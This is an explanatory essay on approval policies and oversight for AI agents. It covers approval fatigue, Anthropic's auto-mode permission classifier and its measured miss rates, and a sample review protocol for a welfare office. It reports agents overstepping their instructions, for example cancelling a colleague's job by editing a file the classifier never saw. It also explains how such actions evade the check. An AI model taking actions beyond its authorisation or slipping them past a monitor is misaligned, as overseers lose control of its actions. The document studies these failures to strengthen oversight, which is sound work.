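Designers of AI agents face the same choice about which actions should need approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let them write rules. None of these methods provided strong protection with little effort from users. Frequent approval requests tire people. Access limits tend to loosen as users click "always allow", and only two products offered any way to tighten them again.

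Wang and colleagues favour asking only about risky actions. They cite a research system that did this and stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments, with a 2% loss in usefulness. No product in their survey had adopted it.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this kind of policy. Their simulated approver handled ten tasks in a session and became more likely to approve with every request.

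| When the agent asks for approval | Sessions in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| For everything | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Selective asking did slightly better than asking about everything, but 25 of its 31 percentage points came from actions that the policy allowed without asking. The policy had mostly replaced bad approvals with actions that nobody reviewed. Kodathala and colleagues warn that they assumed the fatigue model, that its settings change which policy does best, and that they have no data from people. Their simulation isn't evidence that selective asking works, but it does give a reason to check which actions a policy allows without asking.

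Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI wears down the skills the job requires, so adjusting the number of requests isn't enough. They want developers to build agents that support the overseer's thinking, for example by asking people to record their own view first or by presenting related actions together. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate tasks, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

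Some of the evidence for this decline comes from self-reports and early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues also haven't tested their proposals as a package, and some of the proposals add work to a day that is already too long. Breaks and rotation are still worth adopting because they don't depend on tired reviewers noticing their own fatigue. An official who decides a few claims each week without the AI would also keep practising the judgement that the review depends on.

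### Letting software decide routine cases

If people approve nearly everything, an automated check might do better. Claude Code's auto mode is the most prominent example, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic describes how it sorts an agent's actions:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do those covered by a narrow rule the user has written.
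2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier judges everything else. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes, and the run ends if nobody is available to give it.

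In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

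Misses were far more common when researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs without touching anyone else's. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%). More than a third of all actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. For instance, an agent could cancel a colleague's job by deleting it from the file that listed the jobs. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

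Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Anthropic has also strengthened its classifier since, and reports that the classifier's miss rate in later tests with artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The disagreement between these figures means that an auditor can infer little about a check's miss rate on one kind of work from its miss rate on another.

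Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* explains how to write rules that always trigger a prompt. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, so neither the classifier nor a tired person can approve them.

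Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because some decisions depend on facts that no model has. If the file doesn't say whether an extra €300 was a one-off bonus, someone has to ask the claimant or the employer. Their other claim, that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge safety, is weaker. Auto mode was already available the month they wrote that, and it leaves most decisions to a model, although it has fixed rules and a human fallback.

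The welfare office could safely close most of its trivial flags automatically. If two spellings of an employer's name share one tax number, a fixed rule can close the flag without AI judgement. The office should be much more cautious about letting a model close flags that affect payments. A model could find €50 of holiday pay and treat it as explaining a €300 difference, much as auto mode's classifier treated a vague request as consent.

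### Who takes the blame

A reasonable objection to all these checks is that they record the reviewer's failures in detail but not the employer's. Mitchell and colleagues write that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to check the output without giving them the means to do it well. They also describe monitoring reviewers as a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance.

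The objection is right when an office adds checks to an impossible job. If an official has two minutes per flag and a manager who discourages stopping payments, missed flags mostly result from the manager's choices, but the log records them under the official's name. Dropping the checks wouldn't help the official much, though. After a wrongful eviction, the file would still contain their approval, and they would have no evidence that the workload made a proper review impossible.

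The office can make the record fairer by logging the size of the queue and the time available alongside each failure. Officials should be able to send a flag back marked "no time to review" without penalty, and the office should treat this as a problem with the staffing plan. The office should not set targets for the number of claims closed, and whoever decides pay and promotion should not see individual scores. If an official keeps failing after the workload has become reasonable, the office should first try training or a different task.

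These promises are worth more in a written agreement with staff representatives than as a manager's assurance. An office that won't make these promises should measure only the team's results, because officials who expect punishment will learn to satisfy the checks instead of examining the claims.

### One protocol for the 200-flag office

The following protocol is an untested illustration, and a real office would have to replace the numbers with its own. It assumes that a fixed rule closes 120 of the 140 trivial flags, that the 50 reversible flags concern 40 claims, and that two officials share the queue.

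| Flags per day | Check | Minutes a day | What counts as a failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 trivial, closed by a fixed rule | An official re-examines 10 | 3 | One could have changed a payment | Switch off the rule and reopen the flags it closed that month |
| 20 other trivial | A button press once the flag is fully on the screen | 5 | No press by the end of the day | The other official takes it the next morning |
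| 50 reversible | A written reason that names a fact from the file; the other official re-examines 5 | 215 | No checkable fact, or no decision within two working days | Hold only the disputed amount, ask once for the figures, then pass it to the other official |
| 10 irreversible | A first judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, a restatement, and the other official's separate opinion | 415 | Two wrong restatements, no answer within one working day, or disagreement between the officials | Keep paying; a named supervisor decides before the next payment date |
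| 4 planted, two for each official | Comparison with the known answer | 18 | Eight or more misses out of 40 in a month | Check the workload, shorten the queue and test for another month |

The total is 656 minutes, or just under five and a half hours for each official. That leaves time for breaks, phone calls and flags that the other official passes on, but doesn't include the supervisor's time. The second opinions take 200 minutes, far more than any other check.

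The office should also check false alarms each month and look into the work of any official who, based on the re-examined cases, seems to be stopping more than 10% of harmless claims.

Two bad months in a row on the planted cases are much stronger evidence than one. An official who catches 90% of serious claims would fail two particular months in a row about once in 600 times, while one who catches 75% would fail both about two-thirds of the time. If one official fails twice despite a reasonable queue, the office should offer training or different work. If both officials fail twice, the office should stop counting the review as a safeguard, suspend all payment cuts that the AI recommends, and re-examine the month's 200 irreversible flags.

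An office with one official can't run this protocol on 200 flags a day. It would have to use the AI on fewer claims, hire another official, or tell claimants to expect a longer wait.
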